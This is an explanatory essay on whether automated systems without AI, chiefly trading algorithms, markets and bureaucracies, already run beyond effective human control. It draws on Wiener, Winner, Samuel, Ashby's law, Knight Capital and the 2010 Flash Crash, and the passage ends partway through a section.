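# Whether Automated Systems Without AI Already Run Beyond Human Control, and How to Recognise Such Cases

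## What it means to control an automated system

An automated system senses something about its surroundings and acts on it without a person carrying out each step. Examples include a thermostat and a program that sells a pension fund's shares in small lots over an afternoon. Such systems normally have an owner, operators and a way to switch them off. Can a system with all of these still be out of control?

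Informed people disagree about whether automated systems without AI already run beyond human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the potential for people to lose control has "existed for a long time" and does not depend on superintelligent machines. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who described automated share trading for the London Review of Books in 2011, was wary of the familiar stories about runaway computers and wrote that it was not at all clear that automated trading was more dangerous than the human trading it was replacing. People disagree partly about the facts of machines and markets, and partly because they use the word "control" for several different things.

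The systems in dispute are mainly non-AI systems, meaning automated systems that follow rules people wrote and contain no learned model (one whose behaviour depends on numbers that a computer has fitted to data). MacKenzie describes a good example, the "volume participation" algorithm, which an institution uses when it wants to sell a large block of shares without driving the price down. The arithmetic is simple enough to do on paper. The program counts how many of the company's shares were traded in, say, the last minute, offers a number proportional to that count for sale, and repeats until the whole block is sold.

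Many trading algorithms now use machine learning. *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, a report by the Dutch financial markets authority (AFM), covered four major firms that trade with their own money and found that between 80% and 100% of their algorithms for liquid, standardised instruments relied on it. A wider survey, AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), found that 72% of proprietary traders used AI or planned to within a year. Older cases are therefore a cleaner test of whether systems without AI can run beyond human control. An observer can always blame a program's misbehaviour on a learned model, which even its makers may be unable to read, but not if the program is only a few lines of arithmetic. However, safeguards have since changed, so an old case is weak evidence of how a market would behave now.

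People may not control an automated system even when they wrote the rules it follows. Elkus argues in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* that, however exact the code, a gap remains between what a person can specify about a program beforehand and what the program does when it runs. A fixed rule determines the response to each input but not which inputs will arrive, and in a market many of the inputs are the outputs of other people's programs.

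### The control loop and the people in it

Engineers describe control as a loop, a repeated cycle of sensing a situation, deciding what to do and acting on it. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. Then it measures again, and the new reading includes the effect of the heating. A fault at any point in the loop can make control fail. If the sensor sits above a radiator, the heating goes off while the far corner of the room is still cold. If the boiler has no fuel, the room stays cold even when the thermostat reads the temperature correctly and switches the heating on.

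A house with a thermostat contains two control loops. The inner loop runs from the thermometer to the boiler and aims for 20 degrees, a target that the householder chose and the thermostat cannot change. The outer loop runs through the householder, who notices that the bedroom is freezing, concludes that the thermostat is faulty and works the heating by hand. Chin and colleagues allow for this arrangement, since in their account a control loop can act on a subsystem as well as on the outside world. Whether people control an automated system depends on the outer loop, which may not work at all even when the inner loop runs flawlessly and very fast.

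People can have different roles in that outer loop. An approver confirms every action before the system takes it. A supervisor watches the system act and can interrupt it. A rule-setter decides in advance what the system may do and then leaves it alone, as householders do for most of the night.

Trading firms use all of these arrangements. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) notes in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that some firms require a trader to authorise orders, singly or several at a time, before they go to market. MacKenzie describes supervisors who have what amounts to a large red stop button on their screens, and programs that stop trading automatically when prices move unusually far. The automatic stop is a rule-setter's precaution and doesn't require anyone to be present.

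A person who approves each action does not always have more control than one who only sets the rules. According to ESMA, if a program chose the price, timing or size of an order, the activity remains algorithmic trading in law even when a trader signs off on it. An approver who signs off fifty orders at once, using only what the program displays, may be checking very little. The sleeping householder, who only set the rule, has about as much control as anyone could want, because a house takes hours to become dangerously cold.

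### Requisite variety

Even a complete loop fails if the controller has too few responses available. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby expressed this idea mathematically in 1956. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. "Variety" here means the number of distinct possibilities.

Suppose an operator faces 12 possible disturbances and has 4 responses, and the same response never gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each response can then produce the outcome the operator wants for at most one disturbance, so the 4 responses together can secure it for at most 4 of the 12. A second outcome can cover at most 4 of the remaining 8, and a third the last 4. However skilfully the operator chooses, at least 12 ÷ 4 = 3 different outcomes remain possible, and some arrangements of outcomes leave more. The operator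 would need at least 12 responses to have any chance of getting the same outcome every time.

Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. If V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses and V(E) that of the outcomes, all on a logarithmic scale, then V(E) is at least V(D) − V(R). In the example, using logarithms to base 2, that is about 3.58 − 2 = 1.58, the logarithm of 3. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term, K, for buffering. Buffering absorbs disturbances passively, as insulation does in a heated house, so a controller with few responses can do well if buffering absorbs most of the disturbances.

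The assumption about different outcomes matters a good deal for off switches, because some responses lead to the same result whatever went wrong. Cutting the power to a lathe stops it whether the fault was in the belt or the bearing, so one response deals with many disturbances and the lower limit of 3 no longer applies. This is much of the reason off switches are appealing. They are less appealing where stopping has different consequences in different circumstances, as it does for an aircraft engine on the ground and in the air.

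A system can also have a response available and not use it. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. In their example, a heating system has ample capacity, but someone has configured it never to run at full power, so the house gets cold in a blizzard. They read Ashby's law as concerning what the system will do.

A response must also come in time. Chin and colleagues imagine a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. The room would freeze even with an enormous boiler. Heating that warms the room too slowly fails for a similar reason, even if its sensor is excellent. For a person overseeing a machine, the corresponding delay is the stopping time, from detecting a fault to carrying out the stop.

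### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the recognised authority to direct, change or stop a system, which a job title or contract can confer. Effective control is the ability to notice that a system is going wrong and correct it before it causes harm. That ability depends on a working feedback loop, a response that fits the fault, and enough time.

When a firm trades using an algorithm that an outside supplier runs, ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, expects the firm to have an unconditional ability to suspend or terminate the trading without the supplier's consent. This power does not ensure that anyone at the firm will notice a fault soon enough, so ESMA also expects the firm to have continuing access to the algorithm's performance, data and testing records. These expectations come from a non-binding briefing, which does not show how often firms meet them.

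A person can have formal control of a system without effective control, or the reverse. A supervisor who has a stop button but learns of a fault from a customer's complaint has formal control throughout, but no effective control when it matters. A cleaner who unplugs a smoking machine has effective control of it without any authority over it.

From here on, loss of control means the absence of effective control, whether or not formal control remains. (Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.) Under the definition used here, a system with owners, operators and an off switch can be out of control, but whether any real system is out of control is a question of evidence. The definition also makes control relative to a particular harm. A firm may stop a faulty program in time to avoid bankruptcy but far too late to prevent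 the first million in losses. The definition leaves open the harder question of whether a safeguard that people installed last year counts as their ability to correct a fault today.

### Terms from the markets

The best-documented cases come from financial markets, which have their own vocabulary. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something, often with a limit on the price. An exchange's computers match buy orders with sell orders, and the order book is the list of orders not yet matched. A market maker is a trader who continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, hoping to earn the difference. MacKenzie reports that this difference was sometimes as much as 25 cents a share around 1990 and often as little as one cent by 2011.

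Liquidity is the ease of buying or selling without moving the price much. Suppose the order book holds buy orders for 100 shares each at $10.00, $9.99 and $9.98. Someone who sells 300 shares at once pushes the price down by two cents. If market makers have withdrawn and the only buy orders left are for 100 shares each at $10.00, $9.50 and $8.00, the same sale pushes the price down by two dollars.

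A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Index futures follow the level of a share index such as the S&P 500, so the seller gains if the index falls and the buyer gains if it rises. An investor who owns many shares can sell index futures as protection against a fall. Some programs trade on small gaps between the prices of the futures and the underlying shares, and their trades soon spread a disturbance in one market to the other.

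In algorithmic trading, a program chooses the timing, price or size of orders. The European Union's legal definition, as set out in Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, also covers programs that decide whether to place an order or how to manage it afterwards, "with limited or no human intervention". It excludes systems that only route orders to an exchange, confirm them or process completed trades. Regulation Tomorrow's *AFM publishes Market Watch on algorithmic trading* (2023) reports that the Dutch regulator distinguishes execution algorithms, which carry out orders that someone else decided on, from trading algorithms, which can make the decision themselves. Both kinds can fall under the EU definition.

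AFM (2023) put algorithmic trading at 74% of transactions on Dutch capital markets, and according to Regulation Tomorrow, firms from outside the Netherlands carry out most of it. This figure counts transactions rather than money, and a program may split one human decision to sell into hundreds of small trades, so it does not mean that programs make three-quarters of investment decisions. It also does not separate fixed rules from learned models. Estimates can vary widely with the counting method. *ESMA* (2014), a note by the law firm CMS, reports a study of 100 European stocks in May 2013 in which the high-frequency share of the value traded ranged from 24% to 43%, depending on the method. The trend towards algorithms is clear, though, and ESMA now regards professional trading without them as the exception.

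High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that depends on very fast reactions and holds positions only briefly. MacKenzie puts the fastest human reaction to a stimulus as simple as a sudden sound at around 140 milliseconds. In 2011 one London trading platform could already process an order in 124 microseconds, less than a thousandth of that time. No person can approve each order as it is sent. The people who run high-frequency programs can supervise them over minutes or seconds, but within any tenth of a second they control them only through the rules they have already set.

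## The case that some systems already run beyond human control

Someone who controls a program only through rules set earlier depends on those rules being right, or on finding out soon enough that they are wrong. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised this difficulty in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), decades before high-frequency trading. Later writers extended the worry from single machines to companies, government agencies and whole markets.

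### Machines that people understand too late

Wiener disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore always stay open to human correction. He granted that people perhaps cannot build a machine whose behaviour they would never be able to understand. But they may take longer to understand it than the machine takes to finish its work, and their criticism would then come too late to prevent anything. Because people act slowly, he warned, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees and stop, which can happen even when the car is well understood and its brakes work perfectly.

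The owner of a very fast machine may have a working off switch but not know when to use it until it is too late. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because their bodies give them no reliable information about their own position.

Even a slow machine can run beyond human control if people take longer to stop it than it takes to do the damage. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 60,000, and each unsold bottle costs ten cents to make. The owner loses $4,000 a day, so reserves of $500,000 last 125 days. If the glut takes 180 days to show up in his accounts, he goes bankrupt 55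 days before he learns of it.

Much of Wiener's article concerns machines that learn. He noted that checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and concluded that the programs had escaped their makers' fully effective control. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written such a program, soon disputed that conclusion. Wiener's examples of the car and the bottle factory involve no learning, so that part of his argument applies equally to systems without AI.

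Wiener concluded that if people start a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He left open the possibility that they could get the purpose right. He relied on imagined cases and fables, but Nicholas Carr describes a real case in Edge's *A Crisis of Control*. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on a program with a hidden fault, which its programmers took 45 minutes to diagnose and fix. By then the program had made more than four million deals, about 1,500 a second, and had nearly bankrupted the firm.

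Carr compares this failure to what the historian James Beniger called the nineteenth century's "crisis of control", when industry outgrew people's means of keeping track of it. Trains crashed and supply no longer matched demand. People eventually regained control by inventing data processing, including the punch-card machine that Herman Hollerith built for the US census. Carr thinks information technology has itself now outgrown people's ability to supervise it. The history is mildly encouraging, because people regained control by getting better information, which Wiener's factory owner lacks.

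### Aims that people adapt to their systems

Wiener's factory owner knows what he wants, and he will stop production once the news reaches him. The political theorist Langdon Winner doubted that people's aims are so firm. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) asked what truth there might be in the recurring idea that technology has escaped human control, though he admitted that the idea looks bizarre on the surface.

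Winner took the idea most directly from Jacques Ellul, a French historian, sociologist and lay theologian. Ellul used "technique" to mean all rationally ordered methods of doing things, including filing procedures as well as lathes. According to The New Atlantis (2015), Ellul sent a long essay to a conference on technology and doubted that technology could still be put under the control of reason, as the editor of the conference papers wanted.

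In Winner's reconstruction of Ellul's argument, people assume that they already know their ends, such as health or happiness, and stop examining them. They look instead for better means, which they compare by measured efficiency. Eventually these measurements determine every choice, and the person who seems to choose is only "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques", a job that a machine could do. Winner stresses that people are still present in Ellul's account, and that they desire, think and decide at every step. He compares the situation to a car that still has a driver, but where the relationship between driver and car is no longer the one we expect.

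Winner's own main contribution is the idea of reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". One of his examples is the American college entrance examination. A computer could score pencil marks in boxes but not an essay, so pupils practised for questions answered by marking boxes. An official of the testing organisation passed on a warning from teachers that schools would not value writing unless the basic tests required it.

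Winner thought the same thing happens on a larger scale in big organisations. A large technical system depends on many suppliers and customers whose behaviour its managers cannot be sure of, so they try to control whatever it depends on. They buy up suppliers or tie them to long contracts, influence the agencies that regulate them, and advertise to create demand for what they can already make. The purposes that outsiders set are another source of uncertainty, so the managers try to influence those too. His example is NASA, which had fulfilled its purpose by landing people on the Moon. It then proposed a shuttle, journeys to the planets and colonies in space, and he thought the underlying argument was always that the team should stay together.

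Winner wrote that in principle a person is always at the control panel, but that the principle is increasingly hollow. This is close to saying that people have formal control without effective control. However, if people sincerely come to want what a system supplies, they will see nothing wrong unless somebody still defends the earlier aim. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes Winner asking whether the requirements of technology prevail "regardless of the specific character of the men who ostensibly hold power". His question suggests testing whether the system's behaviour changes when the people in charge are replaced.

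### Markets and bureaucracies as machines

In *Our Skynet Moment* (2017), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly applied the idea to the whole financial market. (Skynet is the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.) He calls the market a "vast, world-spanning machine" that resists all attempts to bring it back under control, and compares it to a program with a "fitness function", the score it is designed to raise. By his account, Western governments aimed for full employment for some decades after the Second World War, then for low inflation from the 1970s. Companies meanwhile began to measure success by their share price, partly because they had started paying their managers in shares. O'Reilly cites the 2010 Flash Crash, but the problem he describes developed over decades.

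O'Reilly thinks the market is hard to correct because it penalises anyone who pursues a different aim. A chief executive who lets the share price lag risks being fired or sued. Even founders who have kept control of their companies need a rising price, because they pay their staff in shares. O'Reilly retells the story of the head of one very large company who tried to bring social value into its decisions. She wept as she described how the market had punished her until she reversed course. He also cites the economist William Lazonick, who found that large American companies spent 51% of their profits between 2004 and 2013 on buying back their own shares and 35% on dividends, leaving 14% to reinvest.

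The story is second-hand, and the figures show what companies did rather than what they could have done. O'Reilly names exceptions, such as Amazon, which put long-term investment ahead of short-term profit. He concedes that the machine is not yet autonomous and that robots did not force it on anyone, since "we chose it ourselves". He also describes how governments in the 1970s replaced one target with another and accepted the high unemployment that resulted, so somebody evidently had the power to change the target.

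In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, treats all three as inventions for processing more information than one mind can handle. Each reduces the world to a narrow kind of input: prices for markets, entries on forms for bureaucracies and bits for machines. Each then finds patterns in those inputs without understanding their causes or context. A market can settle the price of wheat even if nobody in it knows all the reasons for that price. Danzig lists the risk of losing control, along with opacity and brittleness, among the familiar attributes of markets and bureaucracies.

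Danzig does not conclude that markets and bureaucracies are beyond control. In the history he describes, regulation follows public disaster. The United States created its Securities and Exchange Commission after the crash of 1929, then tightened its rules after the internet bubble burst in 2001 and again after the financial crisis of 2008. People failed to meet the standard of effective control each time, although their new rules may have prevented a repetition. Danzig adds that people developed controls on markets and bureaucracies over centuries and will have much less time with machines. The machines he means are deep learning systems, however, so his paper offers little direct evidence about systems with fixed rules.

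### The shared argument

Together these writings suggest an argument that none of them sets out in full:

1. People have handed important work to systems that carry on without anyone approving each step.
2. People effectively control such a system only if they can notice and correct its faults in time.
3. With some of these systems, the people who might intervene learn of the fault too late, have no correction that works, or have strong reasons not to use one.
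4. Formal authority to intervene does not remove these obstacles.
5. Therefore some systems already run beyond effective human control, even though they have owners and off switches.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the second follows from the definition of effective control. The argument depends mostly on the third, which is a factual claim. Wiener relies on the part about learning too late, and O'Reilly on the part about strong reasons not to act. Winner also relies on those reasons, but for him they go deeper, because people have come to share the system's aims. He also offers the most support for the fourth premise, with his picture of the person at the control panel. Danzig supports the first premise and part of the third but does not draw the conclusion.

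The version of the argument that O'Reilly and Winner need has a gap. The second premise is only about what people *can* do, and a person with strong reasons not to stop a system may still be able to stop it. To reach the conclusion, they must add the premise that a power people reliably decline to use does not amount to control.

### Three claims that writers run together

The third premise contains three claims: nobody can follow the system, nobody can stop it, and nobody will stop it. Each can be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

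People cannot follow a system if they cannot tell, in time to act, what it is doing or what effect it is having. Winner's example is the American bombing of North Vietnam. In 1966 analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses found that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South. Intelligence reports counted the damage to targets such as bridges and roads but did not show whether that damage reduced this ability. The United States could have stopped the bombing on any day, but it had no measurement that would have shown a reason to stop.

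The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that society can manage without anyone following the whole system if each agency looks after its own concerns and policy changes in small steps. Winner replied that this might stop working if changes came too fast or the system grew too complex. Knight's 1,500 deals a second suggest Winner's doubt was reasonable, at least for markets.

The second claim, that nobody can stop the system, can be true even when everyone understands the problem. Wiener uses the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. The boy can see what the broom is doing, but he does not know the words that would stop it.

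It can be hard to tell whether people cannot stop a system or will not. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise. He then heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west. Moltke answered that this was impossible because the arrangements had taken a year to complete. Just one of the army's 40 corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and as many trains again for its supplies. Winner presents this as a case of a vast system that even an emperor could not stop. But he also reports that Barbara Tuchman, the historian whose account he follows, pointed to evidence that the army could have halted the plan. If she was right, Moltke was either unwilling to try or mistaken about what was possible.

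The claim that nobody will stop a system is also ambiguous, because "nobody" can mean each person alone or everyone together. A chief executive who puts other goals ahead of the share price may lose her job and change nothing. Legislators, shareholders and executives acting together might still be able to change how companies pay their managers. O'Reilly's evidence mostly concerns people acting alone.

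### How far the word "system" stretches

In Wiener's examples, the machine is separate from the person who wants to stop it. But Winner's systems are large aggregates with human beings "fully present, acting, and thinking". O'Reilly's market likewise includes pension funds, corporate raiders and managers as well as trading programs. Shareholder value is an idea that people teach in business schools and write into pay contracts, and no computer has to execute it.

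When a chief executive cannot control a market of this kind, she is largely failing to control the behaviour of other people. Winner quotes a critic, Seymour Melman, who objected to describing people as captives of their weapons: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Winner replied that such criticisms made a great deal of sense and that his approach was one-sided, but he thought it raised questions that people ignore when they discuss politics in more ordinary ways.

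Investors could have punished the same chief executive in a market where human brokers placed every order by telephone. Her defeat is therefore poor evidence that automated systems run beyond human control. The institutional argument is more useful for explaining why a firm might leave a harmful program running when it could switch it off, for instance because the firm would lose business to its rivals. Wiener's argument applies directly to automated systems.

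## The case that people are still in control

Arthur Samuel thought his checkers program remained under his control. In September 1960 he replied in *Science* to an article by Wiener that the journal had published four months earlier, and denied that a machine can have purposes of its own. Samuel did not address the part of Wiener's argument that matters most for trading programs. People who think automated systems remain under control have stronger arguments than his.

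### Samuel's reply to Wiener

Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either ones its programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. In his view, apart from an occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what somebody has put in. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* presents his reply as the computer industry's pushback against a scientist whose warnings had made headlines. Samuel's reasoning does not depend on IBM's obvious interest in calming the public.

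The volume participation algorithm fits his description well. If its programmer sets it to sell 5% of the last minute's volume, and 18,000 shares changed hands in that minute, it offers 900 shares. Nobody chose the number 900, but it follows from the programmer's rule and the number of shares traded.

This is a good answer to one part of Wiener's article. Wiener recalled the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind, and compared capable machines to the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman owners. Unlike a slave, a program that sells shares in proportion to volume has no purposes that differ from its owner's, so it cannot dominate anyone in the way Wiener feared.

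However, Wiener's point about speed does not depend on machines having a will, and Samuel himself supplied evidence for that point. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports Samuel's explanation of why his checkers program beat him. Samuel had given the program one routine for remembering past positions and their outcomes, and another for improving how it evaluated positions. It used no technique that people could not know, but its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. A person therefore could not check the analysis in time to prevent a bad move.

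Samuel also told Burck that people would stay in control because a machine can do nothing until they have shown it how to proceed, and they must first understand the task themselves. People now build learned models without that understanding. Samuel's claim is more plausible for non-AI systems, because somebody had to write every rule.

Even there, "put in" could mean what programmers intend or what they actually write. Nobody at Knight Capital intended its four million trades, but they followed from the software the firm had installed.

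Samuel did not change his mind. He wrote in a commentary on an older paper of Wiener's that Wiener's later fears had proved "largely unjustified" (Samuel, 1981), and in another draft he accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings. Yet he agreed with Wiener's 1952 remark that the danger in machines was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". This is a reasonable view of who is responsible when a program does harm. But people can be entirely to blame for a machine they cannot stop, so the view does not establish whether they can correct the program in time.

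Only a machine whose aims did not come from its programmers at all could refute Samuel's claim that machines lack a will, so no market accident could do so. But if his reply means that people always have effective control, one counterexample is enough to refute it. At Knight Capital, an instruction that nobody intended did serious damage before anyone could correct it.

### Choosing the limits in advance

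A better answer to Wiener is that machines are faster than people, but that this does not matter. A fuse is a thin piece of metal that melts when too much current flows through it. In a short circuit it can cut off the supply within a few thousandths of a second, long before anyone could reach a switch. Anti-lock brakes measure how fast each wheel is turning and, when a wheel is about to lock, release and reapply the brake many times a second. No driver could do this by foot, but few would say that the brakes have taken control away from them. The brakes give drivers more control by letting them steer while stopping hard.

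According to this delegation argument, people control such devices because they set the limits beforehand, when they had time to think, and can change them later. They leave the fast work to the inner control loop and keep the slow work for themselves. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, thought that some problems "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". Trading firms have accepted the same reasoning for their safeguards. If a program can send a thousand orders in a second, only another program can check each one against a limit. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (Shen, 2021), an editorial launching an industry journal, lists automated controls for automated trading among the field's main challenges.

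If this is right, a safeguard that people installed last year can count as part of their ability to correct a fault today, but only where its designer foresaw the situations it would operate in.

How much a designer needs to foresee depends on the device. The maker of a fuse needs to know only that too much current is dangerous and that cutting the supply is nearly always safe. They don't have to predict the particular fault, such as a gnawed cable or a leaking kettle. The designer of anti-lock brakes has to foresee more, because the best way to brake depends on the road. On loose gravel or fresh snow, anti-lock brakes can lengthen the stopping distance, because a locked wheel digs in and piles up material in front of it, which helps to stop the car.

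Trading programs need even more foresight, because stopping them may also do harm. A program that halts after selling futures but before buying the matching shares leaves its firm exposed to a rise in the market. Shen describes how designers can set special parameters the night before a day when they expect unusual trading, such as when the US central bank makes an announcement or an index changes its members. They can also prepare a curve of how much a share's price is likely to fluctuate at each minute of the day. This curve is stable and predictable, but Shen warns that it may stop matching what happens on a particular day. He adds that a bank's approval of a pricing model for use at the end of the day does not automatically cover a version that prices in real time. People therefore have to renew their delegation to a program when conditions change.

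In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange had a device of this sort, called a liquidity replenishment point. If a share's price moved far enough, trading in that share switched from automatic matching to a manual auction, while a market maker with special duties looked for more orders. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, this happened while other exchanges went on trading automatically. *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010) reports a disagreement about the result. Some people thought that orders had gone to the faster exchanges, reducing liquidity, and others thought that the slower auction had drawn in buyers. The doubt was whether a rule for one exchange suited a day when many shares were falling at once and other exchanges did not slow down, and neither view depended on the device having malfunctioned.

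A critic can refute the delegation argument for a particular device by showing that the device worked as designed, met conditions its designers had not considered, and did harm before anyone could change its limits. The argument could still hold for fuses. But the success of fuses is weak evidence that people control trading programs, because the conditions those programs face change partly as other people keep rewriting their own programs.

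### What exchanges and regulators can do

Wiener warned about machines that act both too fast and irrevocably. Trading is fast, but exchanges can cancel some trades after they happen. They can also halt trading, firms can withdraw their programs, and regulators can punish firms and rewrite the rules.

Exchanges and regulators have used their powers over automated trading. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled trades in 326 securities. Within two weeks they had proposed a new rule that would pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price had moved by more than 10% in the previous five minutes. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight Capital for breaking its Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange.

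The proposal for a pause came before anyone knew what had caused the crash. Investigators had more than 17 million trades from a single hour to examine, and Schapiro could offer only working hypotheses, such as a link between falling futures and the selling of individual shares. A pause can still help because, like a fuse, it does not have to suit the particular cause. People may therefore be able to control a market they do not fully understand, which weakens the argument that nobody controls a market if nobody can follow it.

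Rules can also change which programs firms choose to run. An equation that Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies to companies makes this precise. It is called the Price equation, after the geneticist George Price, and has nothing to do with market prices. If w is how fast a firm grows, π is some trait of the firm, and a bar marks an average, then

w̄ × Δπ̄ = Cov(w, π) + the average change inside firms.

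The covariance, Cov, is positive when firms with more of the trait grow faster. Suppose two firms are the same size, and one checks 90% of its orders against safety limits while the other checks 50%. The average is 70%. If the careless firm saves money and grows by 10% while the careful one shrinks by 10%, the covariance is −2 percentage points, and the average falls to 68% even though neither firm has changed how much it checks. If a regulator's fines reverse the two growth rates, the average rises to 72%, and the regulator has made the market more careful without intervening in any order. The example doesn't show whether real fines are large enough to do this. Harré is mainly concerned with firms that use AI agents, but the arithmetic is the same for programs with fixed rules.

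All this takes time. The exchanges did not agree on which trades to cancel until the market was closing, after prices had recovered. They cancelled only trades priced at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price, so an investor who had sold at half price had no remedy. Regulators did not have effective control during those twenty minutes, but they may have had effective control over how often such episodes recur, which is perhaps more important to most of the public.

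The institutional argument would fail if the same kind of accident kept happening after regulators had written rules to prevent it, if the harm became permanent before they could act, or if the authorities had legal powers they could not use in practice. A market crash that exchanges can partly undo supports the argument much better than a power cut that stops a hospital's ventilators would.

### Judging by results

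People can control cars even though drivers sometimes skid. By the same standard, a market that fails rarely, recovers quickly and usually does its job is imperfect but under control. A stock market's job includes letting people trade cheaply at sensible prices, and automated markets have a good record on cost.

By MacKenzie's figures, the gap between buying and selling prices was 25 cents around 1990 and one cent in 2011. For someone who buys 1,000 shares and later sells them, that cuts the cost from $250 to $10. Automation was not the only cause. American exchanges priced most shares in steps of an eighth of a dollar in 1990 and moved to cents only in 2001, so a one-cent gap was impossible in 1990.

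*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, 2011) found that more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, chiefly for large companies. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best prices automatically instead of having clerks send them out by hand, which gave trading programs faster information and led to more algorithmic trading. The exchange introduced the change for some shares before others, so the economists could compare the two groups and separate the effect of algorithms from other changes. They left open whether algorithms would help as much in turbulent or falling markets, which are the conditions in which people worry about control.

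*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, 2022) measures what the fastest trading costs everyone else. It uses London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade, so races between firms to reach the same out-of-date price are visible in them. For a typical large share there was about one race a minute, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. The paper estimates that a market design without these races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%. This does not mean that markets were cheaper when people traded by hand, because investors can be better served than they used to be and still pay for a contest they gain nothing from.

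The benefits are also uneven. According to Shen, some municipal bonds trade so rarely that a program has little basis for estimating their value. He also notes that firms increasingly keep their models of trading costs secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how well the market is doing.

Whether an event counts as a failure can depend on the length of time considered. On 6 May 2010, more than a quarter of American exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like ordinary stocks) briefly lost over half their price. Yet Schapiro reports that the companies running them saw nothing unusual when they calculated the funds' values at the end of the day, because prices had recovered by then. Over the whole day, the market worked for those companies, though not for someone who sold at the wrong moment.

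A good record is also only indirect evidence of control, since a house with a broken thermostat can stay comfortable through a mild spring. To show that people control a system, the record must include disturbances that they, or safeguards they had chosen, corrected. It must also be long. Suppose a market runs for ten years, or about 2,500 trading days, without a disaster. If the chance of disaster is p each day and the days are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^2,500. That is still 5% when p is about 0.0012, or one disaster every 830 trading days on average, so ten clean years are just about compatible with a system that fails every three years or so.

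The argument from results is strongest for frequent, small problems, where the record is long and people can compare automated trading with what came before. It would fail if rare losses outweighed the savings on ordinary days, or if markets had recovered by luck. Average trading costs cannot rule out either possibility, because a few terrible minutes barely change an average taken over years.

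## The view that control depends on whose goal is meant

Chin and colleagues argue that whether people had control during an event such as the Flash Crash depends on which people are meant and what they wanted. They wrote their framework with AI in mind, but most of it applies equally to thermostats, delivery companies and governments.

On this view, control is the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to be met anyway, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that somebody wants. Nobody controls faster-than-light travel, because it is impossible. A lottery player may win but cannot do so reliably, and so does not control the result. People want the sun to rise and it does every morning, but they do not control it, because it would rise whatever they did.

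Effective control concerns a particular machine, whereas Chin and colleagues start from the person. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a great harvest, so power over things is not enough to meet one's goals. It may not be necessary either, since a pensioner with no power over trading programs may still reliably receive her pension.

In this framework, an entity is the party that sets a goal, and a system is the means of reaching it. An entity can be one person, a company or a group as loose as the world's mathematicians. An entity and a system can overlap. The United States government set the goal of putting a man on the Moon, and parts of the same government belonged to the system that achieved it, along with up to 400,000 workers.

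### Four conditions

A party must first be able to set goals and to replace them when they stop making sense. A parliament that cannot convene has lost this ability completely. Someone who applies only for jobs far beyond his qualifications loses it gradually, because even modest goals become unattainable as his money runs out. Goals form a hierarchy, and giving up a lower one in time often saves a higher one. Chin and colleagues also describe a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. She can change her route, book a later flight or call off the trip. If she insists on the original route, she may lose the whole holiday.

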